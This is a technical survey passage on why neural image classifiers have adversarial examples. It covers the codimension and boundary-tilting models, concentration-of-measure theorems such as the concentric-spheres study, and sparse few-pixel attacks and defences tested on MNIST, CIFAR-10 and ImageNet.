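At ε = 0.5, the largest allowed δ is 0.87 for the balls and 1.41 for nearest neighbours. The number of training points needed grows as 1/δᵏ, so when k = 20 the balls need about 18,000 times as many points as nearest neighbours. In general, the ratio is at least 2^(k/2).

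Another theorem shows that if balls around the training points just cover a flat two-dimensional sheet in d-dimensional space, they fill at most about π/d of the tube of the same radius around the sheet, or 0.4% for d = 784. For a k-dimensional sheet, the number of points needed to cover the tube grows at least as (d − k)^(k/2), while the number needed to cover the sheet alone does not depend on d. These figures overstate the danger to a real network, which may label much of the tube correctly even where the balls do not guarantee it. When d − k is large, almost all of the tube's volume also lies near its outer surface, so a large uncovered volume does not imply that errors lie close to the data.

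### Circles and planes in higher dimensions

To vary the codimension alone, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 in spaces of increasing dimension. In each space, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 1,000 points from each circle. The best boundary is always at distance 1 from both circles, but the networks became steadily easier to fool with L2 perturbations as the codimension rose. This held for both FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and an iterative attack that takes 30 steps of length 0.05.

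Adversarial training did not remove the effect. In an experiment with data on two flat square sheets a distance of 2 apart, networks were trained using PGD with an L2 limit of 1, on 450 points whose surrounding balls covered both sheets. Perturbations shorter than 1 still fooled the networks, and the length needed fell as the codimension grew. Training on 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors.

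They also measured the directions of the FGSM perturbations on the circles and found that nearly all were close to perpendicular to the data. The table also gives the share of random directions expected to be this close to perpendicular, which follows from the geometry of a sphere.

| Codimension | FGSM changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
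| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

A curve runs in only one direction at each point, so in 501 dimensions almost any change is nearly perpendicular to it. The high-codimension figures are therefore no evidence that the attack favours unused directions. At codimension 1, the only perpendicular direction runs towards or away from the other circle, so any attack should follow it. The steady loss of robustness is much better evidence for the codimension argument.

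The advantage of nearest neighbours was less clear on MNIST. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell computed perturbations against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, with an L∞ limit of 0.5. These reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on the same perturbed digits. When they designed an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier, it fooled that classifier but not the network, although the altered digits began to look like digits of the new class.

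### How far the two models carry over to deep networks

*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the codimension argument on real images. It inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 pictures. This raised d without changing k, and at least three quarters of the coordinates then carried no information. The accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, rose from 90.47% to 95.63% on pictures that had not been attacked. Twenty gradient steps of PGD, with an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Resetting only the inserted pixels to their constant value restored it to 88.11%, so most of the damage came from changes to coordinates in which the data do not vary.

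That result fits the predicted direction, but it does not show that the extra dimensions brought the boundary nearer. The same network trained without inserted pixels already fell to 0.07% accuracy under the attack, which left almost no room for a further drop. The attack also was not designed for the reset, and an attacker who expected it could have perturbed only the original pixels.

Other recent measurements are evidence against modelling a deep network's decision boundary as a single tilted plane. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around CIFAR-10 images for the nearest boundary point, then repeatedly for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to 50 directions. With a flat boundary, an exact search would stop after one direction, because everything perpendicular to the shortest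 change runs parallel to the plane. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, would allow at most nine directions. In their ResNets, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly through all 50. High codimension leaves room for that many directions, but Paiton and colleagues did not measure which of them lead off the data manifold, and they left the link with overfitting to future work.

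Two papers also offer indirect support. *GeoDetect* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one shared space. It finds that CLIP's internal representations of adversarial images have more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. These directions are in the representation space, not in pixel space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that more robust CIFAR-10 networks have class regions of lower dimension.

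In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out that keeping only the directions of greatest variance improves robustness less than it should if unused dimensions were the whole problem. They suggest that some low-variance directions are needed for the task. In their example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but telling a hummingbird from a large insect requires a feature that varies much less, the presence of a beak. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance feature, so it learns the low-variance one slowly. The network can reach full accuracy while its boundary is still close to the data. They prove that convergence is slow for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks.

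This account and boundary tilting imply different effects from longer training. If overfitting causes the tilt, more training should increase it, but Haldar and colleagues report large gains in robustness from long training and from optimisers that correct for unequal variances. Both effects could occur, since a low-variance direction may reflect a real difference between classes or only noise.

There is limited evidence that overfitting explains why deep networks are vulnerable. In 2018 Tanay and Griffin raised the weight decay (L2 regularisation) of a small MNIST network from 0.0001 to 0.1. Test error fell from 1.6% to 1.2%, and fooling the network took larger and more meaningful changes to the input. They also said that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues for weight decay over adversarial training because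 weight decay stays stable at every strength, but the analysis is for linear models.

*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) extends the measure of tilt to nonlinear networks by comparing the local gradient with the line joining two training images. Networks whose confidence shifted more gradually between classes had less tilted boundaries, but this correlation does not establish what causes the tilt. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST. This is harder to explain by overfitting, since accidental differences in one half should not recur in the other.

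## Two concentric spheres: how a tiny error rate puts errors near every input

According to the codimension argument, adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where there are no training data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found them on the manifold itself. Their classifier had to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, with half of the inputs on each. This problem has an exact solution, because a classifier that measured the length of each input would never make an error.

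### No errors in 20 million tests

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. The trained network made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. They then searched for errors with PGD, taking up to 1,000 gradient steps from each starting point. After every step they moved the point back onto its sphere, so its correct label never changed. The search found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

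A distance of 0.18 is more than half the gap of 0.3 between the spheres, so moving a point outwards that far takes it past the midpoint between the two classes. But points between the spheres belong to neither class, while every point on the inner sphere has a definite label. The puzzle is how errors on the inner sphere can lie within 0.18 of a typical point when 10 million random tests on that sphere found none.

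Networks trained the same way in 10 to 90 dimensions reached a stage where a search from 100 starting points found no errors, although some may still have existed. In 100 dimensions, however, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

### An ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong

To see where such errors come from, Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler "quadratic" network, in which each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs and the output adds up the squares. After a rotation of the coordinates, and up to a constant factor, its score is

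α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

The decision boundary is therefore an ellipsoid that crosses the i-th axis at a distance of 1/√αᵢ from the centre. It separates the spheres perfectly only if every crossing lies between 1 and 1.3, so every αᵢ must lie between 0.59 and 1. A coefficient of 1.1 puts the crossing at 0.95, inside the inner sphere, so the network mislabels points on the inner sphere near that axis. A coefficient of 0.5 puts it at 1.41, beyond the outer sphere.

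With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients fell in the correct range. With 1 million, the network again made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper reports 325 wrong coefficients in one place and 394 in another. It also gives two estimates of the error rate, 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.

An extreme example shows how the mistakes cancel. Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that every axis is wrong. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its squared length almost evenly over the 500 axes, so the sum in the formula is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. An error requires a sum above 1, about ten standard deviations away, so random testing will practically never find one. Yet moving a typical point by 0.36 along the sphere, towards the axes with coefficient 1.1, is enough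 to cause an error.

More training does not necessarily help. When Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 further training steps. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose sharply, because training minimises the average loss, which rare errors hardly affect.

### Concentration of measure

The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, so their average is 1/d and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. For d = 500 this is 0.045. If we call one direction north, a random point's height above the equator is its coordinate in that direction, which is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.045. About 95% of the sphere therefore lies within 0.09 of the equator, whichever direction we call north.

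Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the unit sphere and all its errors form a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, this cap starts at a height of 0.98, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, there is so little area near the pole that the cap has to reach down to a height of 0.104, or 2.33 standard deviations of a random point's height. Most points are near the equator, so the nearest error is typically about 0.104 away.

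No other arrangement of the errors does better. By an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest surroundings, a cap is the error set of a given size that lies farthest from the rest of the sphere on average. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem follows. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

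where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The bound holds for any classifier, whatever its architecture or training.

| Share of the sphere mislabelled | Largest average distance, d = 500 | Largest average distance, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.008 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.268 | 0.015 |

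Lowering the error rate moves the errors away only slowly. To double the distance of 0.104, a classifier must cut its error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. The cause is concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set with a non-negligible share of the probability lies close to almost every point.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this bound with results from 60 trained networks. They trained the quadratic network and two ReLU networks, the larger with 8 layers and 29 million parameters, on five amounts of data, with four random starts for each amount. For every network whose error rate could be measured with 1 million random points, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the bound.

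The first network was probably not so close to the theorem's limit. A cap at a distance of 0.18 would cover about 1 in 35,000 points of the inner sphere, so 10 million tests should have hit it nearly 300 times, but they found no errors. The theorem allows a distance larger than 0.18 for an error rate that low, so the near-perfect fit may not extend to error rates too small to measure.

### Theorems about any classifier

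Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space in which probability concentrates in this way. Suppose that any set holding at least half of the probability covers more than 99% once it is widened by a distance b, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. Then the error set, widened by b, covers more than half of the inputs. If it didn't, the inputs outside it would hold at least half of the probability, and widening that outside set by b would cover more than 99% and reach some of the errors. That is impossible, because every input in the outside set is more than b from any error. Widening the error set by b again therefore covers more than 99% of inputs, so nearly every input is within 2b of an error.

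Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes meet this assumption, as does any distribution with independent coordinates. For independent coordinates, Mahloujifar and colleagues measure distance by the number of coordinates changed, and b is of order √d.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved results that apply even to a classifier with no errors. They assume that images fill the cube of pixel values from 0 to 1 and that the probability density of a class never exceeds a limit U. The smallest possible U is 1, for images of uniform random noise. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With probability at least

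1 − 2U exp(−m²/d)

a random image of that class is either misclassified already or can be made so by changing at most m coordinates. For U = 1 and a probability of 99%, m is √(d ln 200). That is 65 of the 784 coordinates of an MNIST-sized image and 894 of the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet-sized one. The "number of steps" here is the number of coordinates changed.

They also proved an L2 version, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected an error in it in 2026. With U = 1, a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of images in any dimension, although the diagonal of the cube has length √d. A classifier without errors can be vulnerable in this setting only because the classes lie so close together. The altered image may then belong to the other class, in which case it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

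Images could also come from a generator, a function that turns k random normal numbers into an image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the generator is smooth, so that a change of length t in its input changes the image by at most Lt. If no class has more than half of the probability, then for any classifier at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. If images are scaled so that a typical one has a length of about √k, a change of 2L is small when k is large. The altered image also comes from the generator, so the change is on-manifold. Fawzi and colleagues also show that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many adversarial perturbations, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

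### Errors under random noise

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, but an experimenter who adds random noise to an image knows the distribution of the noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to bring the sphere argument to real classifiers. If the boundary is flat and normal noise of standard deviation σ per coordinate causes errors at a rate μ, the L2 distance from the clean image to the boundary is

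σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as long. A classifier that fails on 1% of such noisy images should therefore have an adversarial example very close to the original image.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The formula can miss closer errors that have a different wrong label. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a panda to be classified as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189,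 but an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024.

A theorem about noisy images holds for any classifier, with no assumption about the boundary. If μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. Five networks came close to this limit. The theorem does not directly cover the clean image, but it links robustness to noise with robustness to small perturbations, and in these experiments adversarial training also reduced errors under noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, becoming more robust to small perturbations but not to noise.

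### Whether real images meet the assumptions

The theorem for the cube becomes weak when a class leaves much of the cube empty. Suppose a class uses only half of the brightness range at each pixel of an MNIST-sized image. Its density limit U is then at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the L2 bound guarantees adversarial examples only at distances of about 13 or more, nearly half the diagonal of the cube. Real digits are far more restricted, so the bound is even weaker for them.

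Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that this restriction is necessary for robustness. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume is exponentially small in d. This is because the points inside a high-dimensional region that are at least ε from its boundary make up very little of its volume. For example, in 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has about 10⁻³⁶ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. They also proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart, although their proof does not give a way to learn one from data.

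Such data are now usually called "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) illustrates the difference with random points in a cube of side *a*. Reducing *a* makes the data more localized but does not change how many coordinates separate two sets of points.

In 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization by fitting a box around each class of their food, seed and AI-generated pictures. The volume of the boxes shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−0.8d). With this volume, the L2 bound guarantees adversarial examples only when the typical change per pixel is about half of the brightness range. Their attacks needed changes of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 of that range. The volume estimate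 is weakened by the need to create tens of thousands of images per class by rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals, but a moderate error in the volumes would not close such a large gap.

Higher resolution still made their networks easier to fool, so networks can be vulnerable even when the theorem's assumptions fail. Shafahi and colleagues had already separated the effects of data and dimension. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits by copying pixels leaves the best possible robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. As in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, larger images were easier to attack only when the networks were trained in the ordinary way. A CIFAR-10 classifier was also much easier to fool than one for MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although their inputs have almost the same dimension (3,072 and 3,136).

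### Measuring the limit on real datasets

Gilmer and colleagues looked for an error set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies as far as possible from the others. Because digits vary much more in some directions than in others, the researchers placed the errors at one end of the direction of greatest variance. The average L2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4% and an average distance of about 5.0. The error rate alone therefore does not force errors to be as close to MNIST digits as they are in ordinary networks.

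Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched more systematically. They covered dense groups of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as errors, and counted the test images within the attacker's reach of that region. The table compares their results with adversarially trained networks from 2018 that had similar error rates on unaltered images.

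| Data and L∞ limit | Errors under attack, constructed error set | Errors under attack, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.21% | 52.96% |

The constructed sets may not be the best possible, so the true limits may be lower. Concentration of measure can therefore account for at most 29.21 of the 52.96 percentage points on CIFAR-10. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues found a wider gap with a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Their theorem guarantees that a change of 10% of an image's length can fool a classifier on a quarter of images, but a change of 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained network.

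There is also evidence that the on-manifold errors in the sphere problem are not typical. *When adversarial examples are excusable* found that keeping attacks on the manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors in a controlled image task. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images hard to classify.

### People and targeted attacks

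A theorem about every classifier should also apply to human vision, yet people still recognise images after small changes. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that natural images are localized enough for robust classification. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if people really are robust, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input can describe natural images. The results that start from an error rate are harder to test against people, because they depend on how often people make errors and where those errors lie among all natural images.

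The original theorems also cover only untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack on the cube can end in any region with another label, and these regions together fill at least half of the cube, but a targeted attack must reach one particular region, which may be small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that if every class region fills at least a share V of the cube, the extra L2 distance a targeted attack needs is at most about √(ln(1/V)/π). This bound is 0.86 for ten equal regions and 1.48 for a thousand, regardless of d. In their experiments the extra distance shrank at higher resolution, but the proof relies on the same bounded-density assumption, which their images violate.

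### A distance without a number of gradient steps

Concentration of measure limits how large a change to the input is needed to reach an error, but it does not give the number of gradient steps, because the proofs compare the volumes of sets and do not use the classifier's score. Two classifiers can have the same error set, and so the same bounds, while one has a score that slopes steadily towards the nearest error and the other returns only 0 or 1. The second classifier's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack cannot start.

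Finding a nearby error is a separate computational problem. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that in some concentrated spaces an attacker can find one in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the dimension. That number could still be anywhere from a few operations to far more than any attacker could carry out.

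## Changing only a few coordinates: a count set by the number of classes

The theorems about concentration of measure cover attacks that accept any wrong label. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, wanted to explain the harder, targeted case, where an attacker can move an input from any class into any other by changing only a few coordinates. Here the "number of steps" is the number of coordinates changed, called the L0 size or, in their paper, the Hamming distance.

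Shamir and colleagues argue that changing the output of a network with m classes takes changes to about m coordinates, whatever the input dimension d. For ten digits, they predict 11 pixels out of 784. The √d bound gave 65 for uniformly random images of that size. Their number is smaller because they let coordinates take any real value, so a pixel may end up darker than black or brighter than white.

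### Cells between hyperplanes

Their first model is simpler than a network. It uses m hyperplanes (flat boundaries) to cut the input space into cells, and gives each cell a label. Several cells can share a label, so a class can have any shape that can be built from cells. Each cell is identified by a list of m signs, one per hyperplane, showing which side of that hyperplane the cell is on. With 20 hyperplanes in 20 or more dimensions, there can be 2²⁰ cells, just over a million.

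Write the m values whose signs matter as Mx + b, where M has one row per hyperplane and one column per coordinate. Raising one coordinate by 1 adds that coordinate's column to the m values. The theorem follows from this. If some combination of at most k columns has the target cell's signs, an attacker can get from any point in any cell to the target cell by changing at most k coordinates. (Here k counts changed coordinates and is not the dimension of the data manifold.)

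To prove it, let r be the change that produces this combination, so that Mr has the target's signs. Adding c times r to the input gives

M(x + cr) + b = (Mx + b) + c·Mr

The first term stays fixed while the second grows with c. Once c is large enough, the second term determines every sign, and the point is in the target cell.

For example, let the two values be 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃. At the point (1, 0, 2) they are 4 and −3, so the signs are (+, −). The second column of coefficients, (−1, 3), has the signs of the cell (−, +). Raising x₂ by c changes the values to 4 − c and −3 + 3c, which have the signs (−, +) once c exceeds 4. Changing one coordinate is enough to reach that cell, but the change must be more than twice the largest coordinate of the starting point.

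The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it requires every value to move towards its target sign, even a value that already has that sign. For some pairs of cells, changing only a few coordinates is never enough. If all coordinates are below 1 in one cell and above 2 in another, the attacker must change all d of them. But defining these two cells takes 2d hyperplanes, and Shamir and colleagues are interested in typical cases with far fewer.

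### How many changes are enough

Suppose each entry of M is equally likely to be positive or negative. A single column then has the m required signs with probability 1/2ᵐ, so changing one coordinate is likely to be enough only when d is about 2ᵐ or more. For m = 20, that is about a million coordinates.

Two columns g and h do much better. Their combinations ug + vh fill a plane, and each of the m entries is zero along one line through the centre of that plane. The m lines cut the plane into 2m sectors, each with its own pattern of signs. There are about d²/2 pairs of columns, so together they hit sign patterns about md² times. Setting this equal to the number of patterns, 2ᵐ, gives

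d ≈ √(2ᵐ/m)

For m = 20 this is about 230, compared with a million for one column.

The same count works for k columns. Their combinations pass through roughly mᵏ⁻¹ sign patterns, and there are roughly dᵏ ways to choose the columns, so k changes should be enough once d exceeds about

2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k)

This formula drops constant factors, which matter when k is above 2. For m = 20 and k = 3, it gives d = 14, but keeping the constants gives 27.

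The estimate also assumes that different sets of columns hit sign patterns independently. Shamir and colleagues could not prove this, and in their own test the hits were far from independent. With m = 20 and d = 250, the 31,125 pairs of columns produce 1,245,000 hits on 1,048,576 patterns. Independent hits would cover about 70% of the patterns, but in a random matrix the pairs covered only about 35%.

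The shortfall arises because planes that share a column overlap. All 249 planes through a given column contain that column's sign pattern, and each neighbouring sector has one of the 20 patterns that differ from it by one sign. As a result, about 30% of all hits fall on about 1% of the patterns. At d = 250, the theorem guarantees a two-coordinate route to only about a third of the cells. Shamir and colleagues report that coverage rises rapidly towards 100% in higher dimensions, and an MNIST-sized input has nearly ten times as many pairs of columns as one with d = 250.

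### Following a path of scores through a ReLU network

Because a ReLU network is linear within each of its many regions, Shamir and colleagues could apply linear algebra to it one region at a time. From here on, m is the number of classes, and the network turns d coordinates into m scores. To turn a 7 into a 3, the method works as follows:

1. Take any image y that the network labels 3, draw a straight line from the 7 to y, and compute the ten scores along the line. The scores trace a path of straight segments, which bends where the line enters a new region.
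2. Return to the 7, choose any m of its coordinates and freeze the rest.
3. Within the current region, a change r to the chosen coordinates changes the scores by Ar, where A is an m × m matrix. To move the scores by s along the path, change the coordinates by A⁻¹s.
4. At the edge of the region or at a bend in the path, compute the new matrix and direction. Repeat until the scores equal those of y.

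The final image matches the original 7 in every frozen coordinate but has exactly the same scores as y, so any rule that depends only on the scores gives it y's label.

The method may cross thousands of regions, but it changes the same coordinates every time. L0 size counts each of these coordinates once, no matter how often or how far it moves, and the network's output depends only on the final image. The number of coordinates changed is therefore fixed in advance, although the number of moves is not. The only general limit on the number of regions is enormous, because t ReLU units can be on or off in up to 2ᵗ combinations.

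This argument does not work for L2, since many short moves can add up to a long one. If only 11 pixels change and their values stay between 0 and 1, the L2 size of the change is at most √11, or about 3.3, but it has no such limit if the pixels can take any value. Shamir and colleagues left the L2 case open. Shamir and others later proposed a separate geometric model in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021).

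### Why one extra coordinate helps

With exactly m coordinates, the method can get stuck at the edge of a region because the matrix on the other side gives a direction that leads straight back. Shamir and colleagues call this a reflection.

For example, suppose a network has one score, −|x₁|, and the attacker can change only x₁. If x₁ starts negative, raising it increases the score until both reach 0. Raising x₁ further lowers the score, so no value of x₁ gives a score of 1.

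Now suppose that the score is −|x₁| + 0.5x₂ and the attacker can change both coordinates. To the right of the edge, where x₁ is positive, every point on the line −x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1 has the desired score, so the attacker can head for any of these points, such as (1, 4). In the same way, with m + 1 coordinates there is a line of inputs that give the desired scores. In general this line crosses the plane of the edge, so part of it lies on the far side, which is why the prediction is m + 1 rather than m.

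The method can also fail by taking infinitely many ever-shorter moves towards a point partway along the path. Shamir and colleagues add random choices of direction to escape such points, but they have no proof that this always works.

The argument that the matrices are invertible also has a gap. A random m × m matrix is invertible with probability 1, but the matrices in a ReLU network are not fully random. If fewer than m units in some layer are active in a region, the matrix there has no inverse, whatever the weights. In addition, some input can produce the scores at each point on the path, but the method needs one that does so while most coordinates stay frozen, and such an input may not exist.

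### The MNIST test

In 2019, Shamir and colleagues tested the method on a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, which had 95.72% accuracy on MNIST. They chose the 11 pixels whose brightness varied most across the training images. They then made 1,000 randomised runs, ending any that strayed too far from the path or exceeded 2,000 iterations.

Many runs failed, but the successful ones turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits by changing the same 11 pixels. When the target was a 3, the score for 3 rose from 2.37 to 18.69 and the score for 7 fell from 11.98 to 4.52. All ten scores matched those of the target image to two decimal places. With 10 pixels, the method found no adversarial examples.

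The result supports the construction, but only for one small network. It does not test whether the count follows the number of classes, because m was always 10. The failure with 10 pixels also does not show that 11 is the minimum, because the method has to match ten scores exactly, while changing the label only requires the target's score to be the highest. Even matching the network's probabilities takes only nine conditions, since adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities. The m + 1 count is therefore an estimate of how many coordinates are enough, and an attacker may need to change fewer.

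### Sparse attacks within the pixel range

The number of coordinates an attacker must change depends heavily on whether each can take any value. In a two-class linear classifier with weights of 0.1 and a score of 2, changing a single pixel by 20 can bring the score to zero. If each pixel can move by at most 1, the attacker has to change at least 20 of them. Shamir and colleagues suggest that an attacker could stay in range by making smaller changes to more coordinates, but they leave the exact trade-off open.

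Attacks that keep pixel values in range therefore test the m + 1 prediction only indirectly. Most of them count changed pixels rather than coordinates, and changing one colour pixel can alter three coordinates.

The most extreme of these attacks changes a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for the pixel's position and colour with an evolutionary algorithm that needs no gradient. The algorithm starts with 400 candidate changes, combines them to produce new ones, and keeps a new candidate if it works better than the one it would replace. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, success rates were 23% to 35% for untargeted attacks and 4% to 6% for targeted ones. On a modified test set with blurred, clipped and otherwise altered images, the success rates on three networks were 64% to 73%. Shamir and colleagues cite the attack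 as evidence that one pixel is enough for most CIFAR-10 test images, but this is true only of the modified set. On ImageNet, one pixel fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16% of images.

On the modified CIFAR-10 images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on one network from 69% to 87% for untargeted attacks, and from 20% to 41% for targeted ones. Su and colleagues concluded that the sensitivity of networks may not require the linear explanation, in which tiny changes to many coordinates add up.

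*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced an attack that first tries each pixel at its extreme colours. It ranks these single-pixel changes by their effect on the scores, then tests random combinations, favouring the highest-ranked changes. It changed a median of 7 pixels on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. *SparseFool* (2018), an earlier attack that treats the boundary as flat, needed a median of 12 on both. All these attacks were untargeted, so counts below 11 are not surprising.

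Results on ImageNet better test whether the number of classes sets the count. Croce and Hein also attacked a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, for which m + 1 is 10. The median attack changed 50 pixels, or up to 150 coordinates. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, attacked networks with 1,000 classes and counted each colour value separately. The median attack changed 5 coordinates for an ordinary network and 3, 13 and 23 for three networks designed to resist L∞ perturbations.

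Within the pixel range, the network with fewer classes needed more changes. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the 2024 attack is stronger. Still, there is reason to expect this order, because merging similar classes, such as breeds of dog, removes the boundaries between them, which are often the nearest ones for an untargeted attack.

For targeted attacks on 1,000 classes, the predicted number of coordinates is 1,001, far more than an attacker needs. In *Sparse-RS* (2020), attackers had to reach a randomly chosen label by changing at most 150 colour values, all within range. The best attack succeeded on 93% of images for one network and 94% for the other.

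*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) applies a related idea to attacks that change a language model's internal activations rather than pixels. It hypothesizes that success depends on the ratio of input dimensions the attacker controls to output dimensions that must be fixed. In the simplest case, each input dimension would control one output dimension, much as m coordinates control m scores in the 2019 argument. In experiments, allowing changes to only a fraction of the activation dimensions had the same effect as shortening the attack to that fraction of its length.

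### Adversarially trained networks

Shamir and colleagues predicted that adversarial training would not eliminate sparse adversarial examples, because it changes neither the number of classes nor the piecewise linear form of the network. They predicted the same for defences that add layers.

They thought that adding random noise to the input or applying a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, might also work as defences. They argued that such filters are usually discontinuous, but a median is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the pixels, so this argument does not apply to median filters. A median filter may still help for another reason. It often ignores a change to one isolated pixel, which leaves the method without the invertible matrix it needs.

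The evidence from MNIST is mixed. In 2019 Croce and Hein's attack, which could change 15 pixels, a few more than m + 1, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained network to 0%. But no attack they tried reduced accuracy below 34% on a network trained against L2 perturbations, or below 39.8% on one trained against sparse perturbations. Cinà and colleagues' stronger 2024 attack needed medians of 9 and 16 pixels on two networks trained against L2 and L∞ perturbations. It succeeded within 50 pixels on practically every digit.

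*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) made a sparse attack fast enough to use in training. The attack stores which pixels to change and how far to change them separately, and updates both with gradient steps. The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks when a combination of sparse attacks can change 20 pixels. These pixels contain 60 coordinates, far more than the predicted 11.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with 20 pixels changed |
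|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ perturbations (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against L2 perturbations (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against L1 perturbations (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against Sparse-PGD (two networks) | 84.5%, 89.8% | 36.2%, 61.7% |

Limiting a perturbation's L1 size, the sum of its absolute changes, tends to make it fairly sparse. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained with Sparse-PGD was still 61.2% accurate when attackers could change 200 pixels, or up to 600 coordinates.

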